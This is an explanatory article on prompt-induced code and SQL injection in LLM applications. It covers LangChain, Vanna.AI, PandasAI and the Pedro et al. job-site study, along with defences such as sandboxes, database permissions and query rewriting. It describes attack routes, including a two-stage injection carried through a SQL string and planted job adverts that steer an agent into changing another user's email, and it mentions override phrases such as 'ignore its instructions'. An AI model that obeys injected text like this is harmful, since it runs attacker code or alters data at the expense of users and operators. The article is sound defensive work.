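# Prompt-induced code injection: how attackers steer a model into writing malicious code, and how to test for it with permission

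## How a prompt becomes running code

Prompt-induced code injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker writes input that leads the model to produce code that serves the attacker's purpose. The harm occurs when another part of the software runs the code or when a developer keeps it in a project.

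Prompt-induced code injection combines code injection with prompt injection. Code injection, which is decades old, makes a program run code an attacker chose where it should have received data or harmless code. Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an instruction its operator or user did not intend. In the combined attack, the attacker's text causes the model to write the harmful code.

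### One text from several authors

An application usually builds the prompt it sends to its model by joining text from several sources. The developer supplies standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user supplies a question. Many applications also add outside material relevant to the question, such as search results, an email, a file or the output of another program.

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, describes an imaginary application that explains the difference between two entries in the catalogue. The application's prompt is one sentence with two gaps, which the user fills with identification numbers. If the user adds a request for pirate verse after the second number, the explanation ends in pirate verse. The finished sentence doesn't mark where the developer's words end and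 the user's begin.

Developers of current models try to show the model where each piece of text came from by wrapping it in tags that give its role: system instructions, user message, the model's own earlier output, or material from a tool. System instructions outrank the user's message, and the model should use a web page as information but never follow instructions in it. The model still receives everything as a single stream, tags included. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge where text came from by how it sounds more than by its tag. A model can therefore treat a sentence on a web page as the user's request if it reads like one.

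Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for a name or a number. Developers largely solved it by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database engine never treats a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models offer no such separation, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable. MITRE is more hopeful and rates cleaning user input as highly effective. A program that expects a catalogue number can reject everything else, which is how MITRE's example fixes the vulnerability. But a program that accepts questions in ordinary English has no fixed format to check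 against, so David C's caution seems more appropriate there.

An attacker can type text into the application, which is direct prompt injection, or plant it in material the model will read, which is indirect. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection when most work assumed a malicious user. It describes attackers who place text on a web page that a search will find, send it in an email that an assistant will process, or trick users into pasting it themselves. In David C's example, a recruiter uses an application to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

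### From a question to an executor

The consequences of a prompt injection depend on what the application does with the model's answer. A reply in pirate verse is harmless, but the consequences can be serious even in an application as simple as a calculator.

The simplest form of code injection doesn't involve a model. MITRE's *CWE-94*, the catalogue's entry for code injection, includes a short Python script that adds up numbers the user types, separated by commas. The script reads the list by passing the user's reply to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, so if the user types a line of code instead, Python runs it. The fix is to convert each item to an integer, so that anything else only produces an error.

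Now suppose the developer wants the calculator to accept questions in English. The program puts each question into a prompt, after an instruction to translate it into Python and return only the code. It passes the model's answer to a Python interpreter and shows the result. The interpreter is the executor, the component that runs what the model wrote. In other applications, the executor may be a database or a shell that runs operating-system commands. In research papers, a sink is the point where an application passes text to an executor. Conversion to integers no longer works as a safeguard, because the program now expects code.

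| Stage | Ordinary question | Question with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outside | "What is 17 times 23?" | The same question, with a request that the code also print a random string |
| Prompt | The developer's instruction, then the question | The developer's instruction, then the question and the request |
| Generated code | `17 * 23` | `17 * 23` and `print("marker-4821")` |
| Executor | The interpreter works out the product | The interpreter works out the product and runs the print command |
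| Effect | The page shows 391 | The page shows 391, and the string appears in the interpreter's output |

The random string is a marker, a harmless substitute for the payload, the part of the generated code that does what the attacker wants. A tester has to find the marker in the interpreter's own output, because a model can also copy the string into its reply without running any code. If the marker appears in that output, the generated code ran, and an attacker could use the same route to run code that reads the server's files. Running code of one's choice on someone else's computer over a network is called remote code execution. The damage it does depends on what the sandbox, if there is one, lets the code reach. A sandbox is an environment that limits the running code's access to files, networks and privileges.

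LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, included a calculator of this kind called LLMMathChain. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the public record of the flaw, covers versions up to 0.0.131, which passed the code to Python's `exec`, a function similar to `eval` that can run whole programs. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker could exploit it without an account or a mistake by a victim. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw in February 2025.

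The calculator's later history shows how easily developers can overlook an executor inside a component that seems safer than a full interpreter. By version 0.0.245 of LangChain, the calculator used numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical formulas. An attacker could still run code through it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), and LangChain fixed the problem only in version 0.0.308. Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* traces the cause to numexpr itself, which passed unchecked text to `eval`.

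Similar flaws still turn up in current products. GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, fixed one in October 2026. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026), a logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially run commands in other people's names. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes a record of a flaw in Amazon's Kiro Web, a hosted environment for writing software, before 30 October 2026. With certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, commands in an attacker's content could run in the user's environment when the agent repeated that content to the user.

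The Kiro case raises the question of whether the fault lies in the model or in the application around it. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue that the model usually doesn't create a new flaw but passes the attacker's influence to a component that was already exploitable. They tried five attack scenarios on seven models in a web application they had built, and success rates varied widely. The scenarios made a server send web requests, and the study excluded model-written code, so its success rates don't cover attacks that use such code. The general pattern probably still applies to those attacks, with the executor and its sandbox limiting the worst that can happen and the choice of model affecting how often an attempt succeeds.

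OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, therefore lists the two halves of the problem separately, as prompt injection and improper output handling. Its entry on the second, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers applications that pass a model's output straight to a shell, `exec` or `eval`. The calculator has both weaknesses, and fixing the second would protect it even if the model still followed every injected instruction. Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's August 2026 list, as it had in the previous two, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that few incidents have been recorded. The ranking reflects what practitioners worry about, which is weaker evidence than a count of attacks.

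### Code that runs at once and code that stays

The calculator runs the code moments after the model writes it, and nobody reads it first. Vanna.AI, a library that answers questions about a database, ran the Python that drew its charts in the same way. An attacker needs only one successful attempt to affect the machine running the application.

A developer who writes software with a model's help faces a slower kind of harm. Say the developer wants the number-adding script, and the coding assistant reads the rest of the project for context, including a library from the internet in which an attacker has planted a comment meant to steer the model. The assistant suggests the version with `eval` instead of the one that converts each item to an integer. The developer keeps the suggestion and nothing goes wrong that day, but months later, when the program is in use, anyone who notices the flaw can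 run code by typing it into the number field. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had named imported code as a place to hide such text.

This second attack can fail at points that do not exist in the first. The developer may spot the `eval`, a colleague may reject it in review, or the finished program may never be exposed to outsiders. Counting how often a model wrote the vulnerable version does not measure whether anyone accepted or exploited it. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, therefore means little unless the experimenter states whether success means that the model wrote the code, a developer accepted it, or someone exploited it. Coding agents, which read a project, edit its files and run commands on a developer's behalf, can cause both kinds of harm in one session.

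### Problems that look similar

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce material that its maker has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a crime. An attack on the calculator may not need a jailbreak, because a line that prints a string or opens a file is ordinary programming. A jailbroken answer that is only displayed on the screen runs no code. Sources define the terms differently. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates text of higher authority. MITRE advises that jailbreaking, and indirect injection through sources the application should not have trusted, may belong under a different heading from CWE-1427, so a search of vulnerability records for that heading alone could miss relevant cases.

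Poisoning the training data changes the model itself, before any application has sent it a prompt. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists this as a separate risk in the 2026 edition. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, and its influence ends if the planted text no longer reaches the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that prompt injection takes less technical skill than planting a hidden behaviour in a model, and requires almost no control over the model.

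A model can also write insecure code without an attacker. It may write the `eval` version of the script simply because many people have written it that way. That code is just as weak, and reading it will not reveal whether anyone steered the model. Testers can measure how often the weakness appears anyway by running the same test without the injected text, as a control. They need more than one control run because the same prompt can produce different code each time.

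### Could anyone exploit the flaw without the model?

Software that contains a model also has flaws in which the model plays no part. To separate these from the rest, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one whose exploitation "must involve an LLM". The flaw in the LangChain calculator meets this definition because the attacker's words become code only when the model translates them. CVE-2024-11394, a flaw in Transformers, a popular library for running models, falls outside it because harmful code runs while the library loads an attacker's malicious model file, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

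To count the known flaws in which a model is a necessary step, Ma and colleagues took 230 open-source components from huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. They collected the matching records from three public vulnerability databases and had 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five security researchers labelled the records independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and did not count doubtful cases as needing the model. They judged 116 records to be related to LLM systems and found that 41 of those need the model. Ma and colleagues found only 11 such flaws among the 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier collection.

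Of the 41 flaws, 20 involve generated code or expressions, and 7 involve generated database queries. In another 7, the harm comes from which tool the model chooses or what values it passes to the tool. In the last 7, an application displays the model's output unsafely (4) or misreads it in a dangerous way (3). The highest severity rating, critical, applies to 51.2% of the flaws.

Ma and colleagues' collection, LiLCVE, contains published flaws in open-source components from 2023 to 2025. It can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are in private applications or hosted services, and 41 is a conservative figure even for the components it covers. A critical rating also doesn't measure how often a live model would write the harmful code. Ma and colleagues did not test this; they tested repairs by replaying fixed examples of malicious output.

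Those repairs suggest where to stop an attack. LlamaIndex, another library for building applications on models, ran model-written queries directly on a database, and an attacker could use such a query to create files. An automated repair tool blocked a list of dangerous words, which also stopped harmless queries containing "attach". The library's developers instead made the database engine block the dangerous action, whatever words the model used.

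The test also does not count one of the two outcomes. If a developer keeps the `eval` script that a planted comment led the model to write, anyone can exploit it later, even if no model is involved. Under Ma and colleagues' definition, it is then an ordinary code injection flaw, and its entry in a vulnerability database need not show that a model wrote it or that an attacker influenced it.

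## Vanna.AI: a request for a chart that ran as Python

Vanna.AI is an open-source Python library that lets people ask questions about a database in plain English. A model translates each question into an SQL query, and the library runs the query and draws a chart of the result. Developers can offer it to users through a notebook, a website or a Slack bot. In 2024, two researchers found that someone who could ask it a question could also run Python code on the machine hosting the library.

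Natan Nehorai found the flaw at JFrog, which sells tools for building and securing software. JFrog's advisory, *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024), came out on 31 May under the number CVE-2024-5565. Tong Liu found the same flaw independently and reported it through the Huntr bug bounty, and it received a second number, CVE-2024-5826. JFrog's longer account, *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), explains that the company's researchers were looking for SQL injection because the library connected a model directly to a database. They were surprised to find a more serious problem in the feature that draws charts.

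### From the question to the chart

Suppose a user asks how many orders arrived each month. Vanna's `ask` function puts the question into a prompt with information about the database and instructions to write a valid SQL query without explanations. Vanna then runs the model's query and keeps the result as a table.

Unless the developer has turned charts off, Vanna then builds a second prompt to get Python code that charts the table with Plotly, a graphics library. The prompt contains the question, the query, and the names and types of the table's columns. Vanna extracts the code from the model's answer and passes it to `exec`, as LangChain's calculator did.

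| Hand-over | Text | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|
| User to `ask` | The question | The user |
| `ask` to the model, first prompt | Guidelines, information about the database, the question | The developer, except for the question |
| Model to the database | The SQL query | The model, which the question can steer |
| `ask` to the model, second prompt | The question, the query, column names and types, a fixed request for chart code | The user controls the question and can influence the query; the developer controls the request |
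| Model to `exec` | Python code | The model, which the question and the query can steer |

The second prompt doesn't include the rows of the result. The model writes the chart code first, and the code then receives the rows as a table. A customer who could only store text in the database, for example by filling in a name field, therefore had no obvious way to steer the chart code. JFrog described a direct prompt injection by the person asking the question.

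Vanna also gave that person's text too much authority. In the second prompt, it put the question and the query in the system message and its own request for chart code in the user message. A model that ranks the two roles as its developers intend would give the attacker's words priority over Vanna's request. JFrog did not measure how much this arrangement helped the attack, but a model that respected roles more strictly would not have fixed the problem and might have made it worse.

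### Why a valid query did not protect the second prompt

JFrog's first attempt failed. The researchers told the model to disregard its instructions and laugh, and it did. Vanna tried to run that reply as SQL, the database returned a syntax error, and no chart followed. The database acted as an accidental filter, because Vanna went on to the chart step only if the model's first answer was a query that ran.

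But a valid query can carry ordinary text. SQL lets a query return a fixed string without reading any table, as in this harmless example:

`SELECT 'marker-4821'`

The database returns the words between the quotation marks without interpreting them, so the query is valid whether they are a random string, a customer's name or an English sentence addressed to a model. Vanna then copied the whole query into the second prompt. Quotation marks don't reliably separate data from commands in a prompt as they do in SQL, so the model could read the quoted sentence as an instruction about the code it was about to write.

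In this two-stage injection, the attacker gets the model to reproduce some text in its first answer, and that text steers the second. The check between the stages tested whether the text would work as SQL, which doesn't show what it might do in a prompt. A stricter check of the same kind would have failed too. A rule allowing only read queries would accept the example above, and so would a read-only database account. A ban on quoted strings would stop it, but would also block routine queries, such as one for customers whose country is 'France'.

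Without the query, the second prompt would still have contained the question word for word. An attacker could try to write a question with one part that produces a working query and another meant to influence the chart code. JFrog identified both the question and the query as injection routes.

### A list of files as proof

The researchers used this route to add one line of Python at the start of the chart code. The line listed the files in the current directory. The proof in the earlier JFrog advisory printed only the directory's location. Neither proof opened a file, changed anything or contacted another machine.

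A list of files is good evidence that the code ran, because a chart of query results doesn't need one and a model that has never seen the directory can't reliably guess its contents. Other Python injected the same way would have run with the application's permissions, so it could have read the application's files or used its database connection. JFrog didn't report how many attempts it made, so its proof shows that the attack can work but not how often a given model would produce the injected code. A tester can show the same thing without revealing file names by using a random string on an isolated copy of the application.

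The JFrog advisory rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10, while Liu's report has a score of 9.8 in *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), a record republished by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The higher score is for an attack that requires no account and no unusual conditions. That fits a public website with no login, but not a notebook on an analyst's laptop, where the person asking the question can already run any Python code.

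### The maintainer's answer

Vanna's maintainer responded to the disclosure with a *Hardening Guide*, which relies on much the same distinction. It describes the default settings as a quick way to get a personal assistant or demonstration running. It advises developers who open Vanna to other users to add a login, because the starter interfaces have none, and to give the database account only the permissions it needs. The guide acknowledges that the chart function can produce any Python code and recommends running that code in a sandbox. A developer can instead make the function return an empty string, so that Vanna draws the chart from fixed defaults.

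The advice is sound, but each measure protects something different. A read-only database account limits what a query can do to the data but has no effect on Python running in the application. A login limits the possible attackers to people with accounts. Only the last two measures address the `exec` call, and both depend on the developer finding the guide and changing how the library behaves. Charts were on by default, so an application that passed a stranger's question to `ask` without changing that setting was vulnerable.

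### Did later versions fix it?

The public records differ on which versions are affected. Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package* (2024) covers every version and lists no fix. OSV's *vanna vulnerable to remote code execution caused by prompt injection* (2026) lists 0.6.2 as the last affected version but doesn't name a fixed one. Version 0.6.2 was probably the newest release when Liu reported the flaw. Security scanners can read OSV's database automatically, and a scanner that relied on this entry would not warn a developer about any later version.

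Vanna 2.0.2, a later version, still contained the same path. In March 2026 a user called Goku reported to VulDB, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, that it passed model-written Plotly code to `exec`. The report, VulDB's *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution* (2026), led to a new record. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4511* (2026), the flaw is in the package's `legacy` folder and affects versions up to 2.0.2, an exploit is public, and the vendor did not respond to an early warning. A companion record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4513* (2026), describes an SQL injection flaw in the old `ask` function, also in versions up to 2.0.2.

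In the 2026 record, the `exec` flaw scores 6.3 under one version of the standard scoring system and 2.1 (low) under a newer one. In 2024, essentially the same path scored 8.1 and 9.8. A developer who fixes flaws in order of score could treat the same `exec` call as an emergency or ignore it, depending on which record they read.

The location in the `legacy` folder matters because version 2.0 was a complete rewrite, according to the project's page, *Vanna 2.0*. The rewrite kept the old code so that existing applications could still use it through an adapter. Vanna's *Migration Guide* says the adapter passes on the old function for running SQL and the stored examples, but it doesn't mention the chart code. In the new design, the model seems to choose a chart type, two columns and a title instead of writing Python. This description comes from *Custom Charts*, a page in Vanna's documentation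 which warns that a model wrote it and that it may be inaccurate.

An application built entirely on the new design probably no longer uses this path, but one that calls the old `ask` function with charts on still does. A developer needs to check which functions the application calls, because the version number alone doesn't show this. The owner archived the project's repository on 29 March 2026, eight days after the new record appeared, making it read-only. Anyone still using the old functions should not expect a fix from that repository.

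### The model's fault or the application's?

JFrog's view supports blaming the model, because the company regards models' failure to separate a developer's instructions from a user's text as a weakness by design. If models could reliably tell the two apart, and Vanna had labelled them correctly, the model would have treated a sentence inside a query as part of the query, not as a developer's instruction.

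In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, security writer Daniel Miessler argues that a weakness of this kind should be called a vulnerability even when nobody can remove it. He compares it to a frail public figure who has to appear among thousands of people. The crowd is part of the job, but any assessment of the danger should still include it. On this view, developers who call prompt injection merely a way to deliver other attacks will underestimate the risk of adding a model.

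The record of Liu's report, as INCIBE reproduces it, blames the application, giving the root cause as the lack of a sandbox around model-written code. The definition of prompt injection also points to the application. Willison (2024), who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking. In the definition that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection is an attack on applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. The application does this joining rather than the model, and Vanna's code did it twice.

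We can test the two positions by changing one part at a time. If Vanna had used a model that was much harder to steer, attacks would have succeeded less often, but the path to `exec` would still have been open, and an attacker who could ask many questions would have needed only one success. If Vanna had kept the same model but drawn its charts from fixed defaults, even an attacker who steered the model on every attempt could not have run any Python through the chart feature.

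PandasAI, another library, answers questions about tables of data by having a model write Python, which the library then runs. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* includes a demonstration in which a few lines of code replace the model and always return the same harmful program. Because the output doesn't depend on the question, the demonstration involves no prompt injection and tests only how the library handles a harmful program. A well-built application should pass this test, since its developer can't rule out that a real model will return such a program.

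The application is more to blame than the model for code execution, because its developers could have prevented the harm without improving the model. The model still affects how likely an attack is to succeed, and it bears more of the blame for harms that don't need an executor. For example, a steered model might write a query for the wrong month and give a manager a false sales figure, and a sandbox would still run that query.

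"The application" also covers two groups of people. The people who wrote the library chose to run generated code by default, and the developers who used it decided who could ask it questions. The *Hardening Guide* gives most of the work to the second group. Vanna supported websites and Slack bots, where strangers or colleagues ask the questions, and this division of work would be reasonable only for a tool limited to personal notebooks. The people who wrote the library were better placed to make the safe behaviour the default.

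### Four possible fixes

Vanna's second prompt already told the model to respond only with Python code and no explanations. The line that listed the files was Python code, so the model could follow both Vanna's instruction and the attacker's. A longer instruction that forbade anything unrelated to charts might lower the success rate, but it would still be text in the same prompt as the attacker's request, and JFrog advises developers not to rely on such instructions as a defence.

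A code filter inspects generated code and refuses to run anything that looks dangerous. PandasAI had such checks, but NVIDIA's security team found that an attacker could bypass them and run arbitrary code (CVE-2024-12366). CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) notes that the library implicitly trusted whatever code its agent generated.

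The history of the repairs is a better argument against relying on filters than the original flaw is. NVIDIA reported its findings in June 2024, and the maintainers released their first repairs in July. In November, NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration attack that worked despite the repairs. The maintainers later added a check in which a model judges whether the code is safe, but NVIDIA expects attackers to get around that too. Python has many ways to write the same action, and an attacker needs to find only one that the filter's author missed. Filters can still stop crude attempts, so they are worth having in front of a stronger barrier.

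The PandasAI maintainers also released a sandbox. NVIDIA rates running the code alongside the application as high risk, in a container on the same machine as medium risk, and on a separate machine as low risk. It also recommends isolating each user's session so that one person's code can't reach another person's data.

Chart code needs only the table, the graphics library and a way to return the picture, so a sandbox for Vanna could leave out the database password, the application's files and any network connection. If the developer leaves one of these inside, the code can use it. Even a strict sandbox has to give the code the table it is charting, so an attacker could still make the code draw a misleading chart. Sandboxes also take work to run and maintain, which may explain why a library designed for quick demonstrations didn't include one.

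The most reliable fix is to stop running model-written code. The JFrog advisory recommended turning charts off when questions come from outside, while the empty string in the *Hardening Guide* keeps the charts but stops the model from drawing them. A third option is to have the model describe a chart without programming it. Wren AI's *Chart generation* documents a similar product that answers questions with a chart specification, a structured description that a charting library turns into a picture. The application can check this specification against a short list of chart types and the columns that exist.

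A chart specification is less flexible than chart code, because users can have only the charts that the format allows. It is also safe only if the program that reads it treats it as data, which numexpr failed to do with formulas in LangChain's calculator. A developer who replaces chart code with a specification has to check the charting library for the same problem.

A specification is enough for Vanna's usual job, such as a bar chart of monthly orders, so there is little reason to accept the risk of running generated Python. A tool like PandasAI is harder to change because its users want analyses that nobody listed in advance, so it has to run code and needs the sandbox.

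## LangChain: questions that became harmful database queries

JFrog's researchers began their work on Vanna by looking for SQL injection, which a team in Lisbon had studied a year earlier in LangChain. LangChain offered ready-made chatbots that answer questions from a database. The model writes a query, LangChain sends it to the database to execute, and the model turns the result into an answer. The team's paper, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023), calls the attack prompt-to-SQL injection. The attacker's text leads the model to write a query that reads or changes data the attacker has no right to. A revised version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), appeared at ICSE, a software engineering conference.

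### A job site built for the test

The researchers built a small job site to attack. Its database has one table of users and one of job postings. In the preprint's example, the users are John and Alice, and John has posted three jobs. Each user record has a name, an email address and a phone number, so an attack can reach personal details without exposing a real person. Visitors can ask a chatbot questions, such as which London jobs pay best, and can type job descriptions into an ordinary form.

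The chatbot's connection could read every table and run any kind of statement. The sample code logs in as `postgres`, the database's default administrator. Pedro and colleagues call this arrangement naive, but it let them test the model as the only safeguard. The same attacks would do less damage to an application with a more limited connection.

Even a tiny database with a few invented records is probably enough to show whether an attack works. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) studied systems in which several agents work together and one of them queries a database. It compared databases of three sizes and found no consistent link between size and the number of attempts an attack needed.

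LangChain offered the chatbot in two forms. The SQL chain runs one query per question. It gives the model a template with labelled spaces for the question, query, result and answer. The model writes the query, LangChain runs it and adds the result, and the model then writes the answer. The SQL agent can run several queries for one question and reads each result before choosing its next step.

### Seven attacks

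Three of the attacks used LangChain's default template, which didn't restrict the kind of query, so the researchers could ask directly for what they wanted. For the other four, they added rules to the template. One rule banned any statement that changes data, and another limited answers to the logged-in user's records. In two of these four, the attacker never used the chatbot and only stored text in a job description.

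The researchers set GPT-3.5's randomness to zero, but its output can still vary slightly, so they ran each attack 30 times.

| Attack | Where the attacker's text went | Success, chain | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change a record | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| List a whole table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a rule against changes | Chat | 100% | 100% |
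| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Falsify the answer to another user | Job description | 100% | 60% |
| Change a record during another user's question | Job description | Not applicable | 100% |

The conference version reports the same success rates, but from 20 runs of each attack on a later version of LangChain. Either number of runs is enough to show that the attacks were repeatable.

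A rate of 100% means that one carefully worded attack worked every time it was repeated. The researchers chose these seven examples from many they had tried. In the conference version, Pedro and colleagues also describe 361 prompts written to attack the same site, of which only 75 (21%) achieved one of the four attacks on restricted templates. An attacker who can keep trying could still find a wording that works.

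### How a job advert changed another user's query

Unlike Vanna, LangChain includes the rows of a query's result in its second prompt, because the model needs them to write an answer. Text that one user stores in the database can therefore reach the model when someone else asks a question.

In the simpler indirect attack, the attacker planted a job description containing an instruction to report that there were no jobs. When another user asked for the current job descriptions, the model wrote an ordinary query. The database returned the real jobs along with the planted text, but the model answered that there were none. No harmful query ran, so this was prompt injection without code injection. When the attack failed on the agent, the agent either left out the planted entry or listed it like any other job.

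The other indirect attack did change a query:

1. The attacker posts a job. Its description asks for a change to another user's email address.
2. Someone else asks the agent for the descriptions of all jobs.
3. The agent writes a harmless query, and the result includes the planted text.
4. The agent writes a second query, which puts the attacker's address in the other user's record.
5. The agent repeats the first query and answers the question, leaving out the planted job.

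The attacker could then take over the account by requesting a password reset. The person who asked the question would see a normal list of jobs. The attacker needed only permission to post a job. The chatbot made the change through its own database account, which was allowed to make it.

This can't happen with the chain because it runs only one query. That query has finished before the model reads the planted text, so the text can affect only the answer. The agent, however, can still write more queries after it reads the text. A tester could check for this on a test copy of the database by adding a job description that asks the agent to write a random string to an unused column. If the string appears there, the agent ran a second query.

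### Other models and applications

The researchers repeated the attacks on six more models. They first checked that each could answer ordinary questions, because a model that can't write a working query will also fail to write a harmful one. Two open models, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run the agent, so the lack of agent results for them is not evidence that they are safe.

The attacks on restricted templates worked on the other four models, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with some exceptions for the multi-step attack. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address but then revealed the attack in their answer or kept repeating the update. GPT-4 resisted the multi-step attack in the preprint but not in the conference version. It was the hardest model to manipulate and needed more complex prompts, which often confused the weaker models. The researchers rewrote most of their prompts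 to suit each model, so an attack may fail only because of its wording.

For the conference version, the researchers also tested five open-source applications by other developers. They installed each one on their own machines, in separate containers, because they considered it unethical to attack copies in use online. Two outside security analysts, with up to three hours per application, succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. A model the researchers had trained to write attack prompts succeeded in 11 of the 23, with up to 40 attempts at each.

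Some attacks did not apply to every application. Dataherald's code blocked any query that changes data, and Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question. *Words Become SQL*, a follow-up article by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), points out that limits like these blocked whole classes of attack. GPT-4 was more resistant, but that did not stop a determined attacker.

### Four defences

The preprint proposes four defences. To test them, the researchers added a chatbot to an online bookshop and used a public collection of about two million book reviews. For the indirect attacks, they planted the malicious text in a review.

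| Defence | What it does | What it blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database permissions | Gives the chatbot an account that can only read | Every attack that deletes or changes data | Almost no delay; a second database connection |
| Query rewriting | Limits each query to the user's own records | Listing a whole table; reading another user's data | 1.9 milliseconds; the developer must list the sensitive tables |
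| Second model as checker | Inspects results before the main model sees them | Both attacks through stored text | About 0.4 seconds; it can miss attacks |
| Preloading | Puts the user's own data in the prompt in advance | Listing a whole table; reading another user's data | 0.7 milliseconds; longer and more expensive prompts |

Permissions, rewriting and the checker together cover all seven attacks, so adding preloading covers no more. Preloading means the model doesn't need to query a table, but an attacker could still ask for the table if the chatbot's account can read it.

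Query rewriting works even when the model has written exactly what the attacker wanted. Suppose user 5 gets the model to request everyone's email address. A program replaces the table name in that query with a smaller query of its own:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

The database runs the inner part first, so the outer part reads only user 5's record. The number 5 has to come from the site's login system, because a user could lie about it in the chat.

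The checker is the only one of the four that stopped the falsified answer, because that attack needed no forbidden query. In the conference version, a GPT-3.5 checker caught 55% of 60 planted texts when it was given only the query's result, and 88% when it was also given the user's question. It caught all 60 when it also had to write out its reasoning first. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. In a larger test, it caught 99.55% of 1,120 planted texts, missing about five. However, the original attacks targeted the chatbot, and an attacker who knew about the checker would try to fool both.

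Another option is to keep stored text away from any model that writes code or queries, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends. This would stop the multi-step attack, but the agent could no longer use one result to decide what to look up next. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that such designs limit agents to queries developers defined in advance. That limit seems acceptable for a job site with a few common questions, but an analyst exploring unfamiliar data would lose much of the agent's value.

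### A rule in the prompt and a permission in the database

The rule against changing the data stopped a simple attack, in which the researchers told the model to ignore its instructions and delete the users table. But a longer message that imitated the layout of LangChain's template succeeded in every run. The rule and the attack were both text in the same prompt, and the result depended on which influenced the model more.

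If the database account is read-only, the longer message could still lead the model to write the statement that deletes the table, but the database would reject it because the account doesn't have permission to delete anything. The attacker's wording can't affect that check, because the database doesn't receive the conversation.

The privacy rule failed in a similar way. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record that belonged to both users, which returned nothing. When user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the condition that protected the record. The prompt contained the correct user number and an instruction not to let the user change it, but the model followed the claim.

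Permissions solve this second problem only if the database can identify the user. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many chatbots use one shared account for everyone, so the database can't distinguish a manager from a stranger. PostgreSQL, the database behind the job site, can restrict access to particular columns and rows as well as whole tables. The preprint's view that permissions are too coarse for private records, because they apply to whole tables, is therefore too pessimistic. To restrict rows by user, the application has to identify the user to the database in a way that a model-written query can't alter. A simpler measure is to move sensitive information into tables that the chatbot's account can't read.

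The conference version replaced permissions with a query checker, a program that lets through only statements that read data. The researchers made the change because developers have to set permissions in the database, while the checker can run inside LangChain. It blocked the same four attacks and took 0.7 milliseconds. A checker makes sense for people who write a library, but someone building an application can use both, and permissions are the better place to start because a checker has to interpret every query correctly. *Words Become SQL* mentions recorded flaws that let attackers get past tools that were supposed to be read-only.

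Rules in the prompt are still useful for ordinary users. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the database rejects a query, the user may get an error instead of an answer. A model whose prompt includes the limits can decline the question or find a permitted way to answer it. If the model makes a mistake, the database permissions still protect the data.

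### Results on newer models

The models in the original study date from 2023, and its exact success rates have little value as a guide to current ones. Work from 2026 suggests that newer models follow written access rules more often, but not reliably. Fei and colleagues gave models a user's permissions in the prompt and asked ordinary questions, with no attacker. The share of cases in which a model broke the rules rose with the difficulty of the three question sets:

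| Model | Spider (easiest) | BIRD | LiveSQLBench (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |

Fei and colleagues also trained an open model to follow such rules. On Spider, its violations fell from 50% to 6%, but it then refused a permitted question in about 20% of all cases. They conclude that the database should still enforce the limits.

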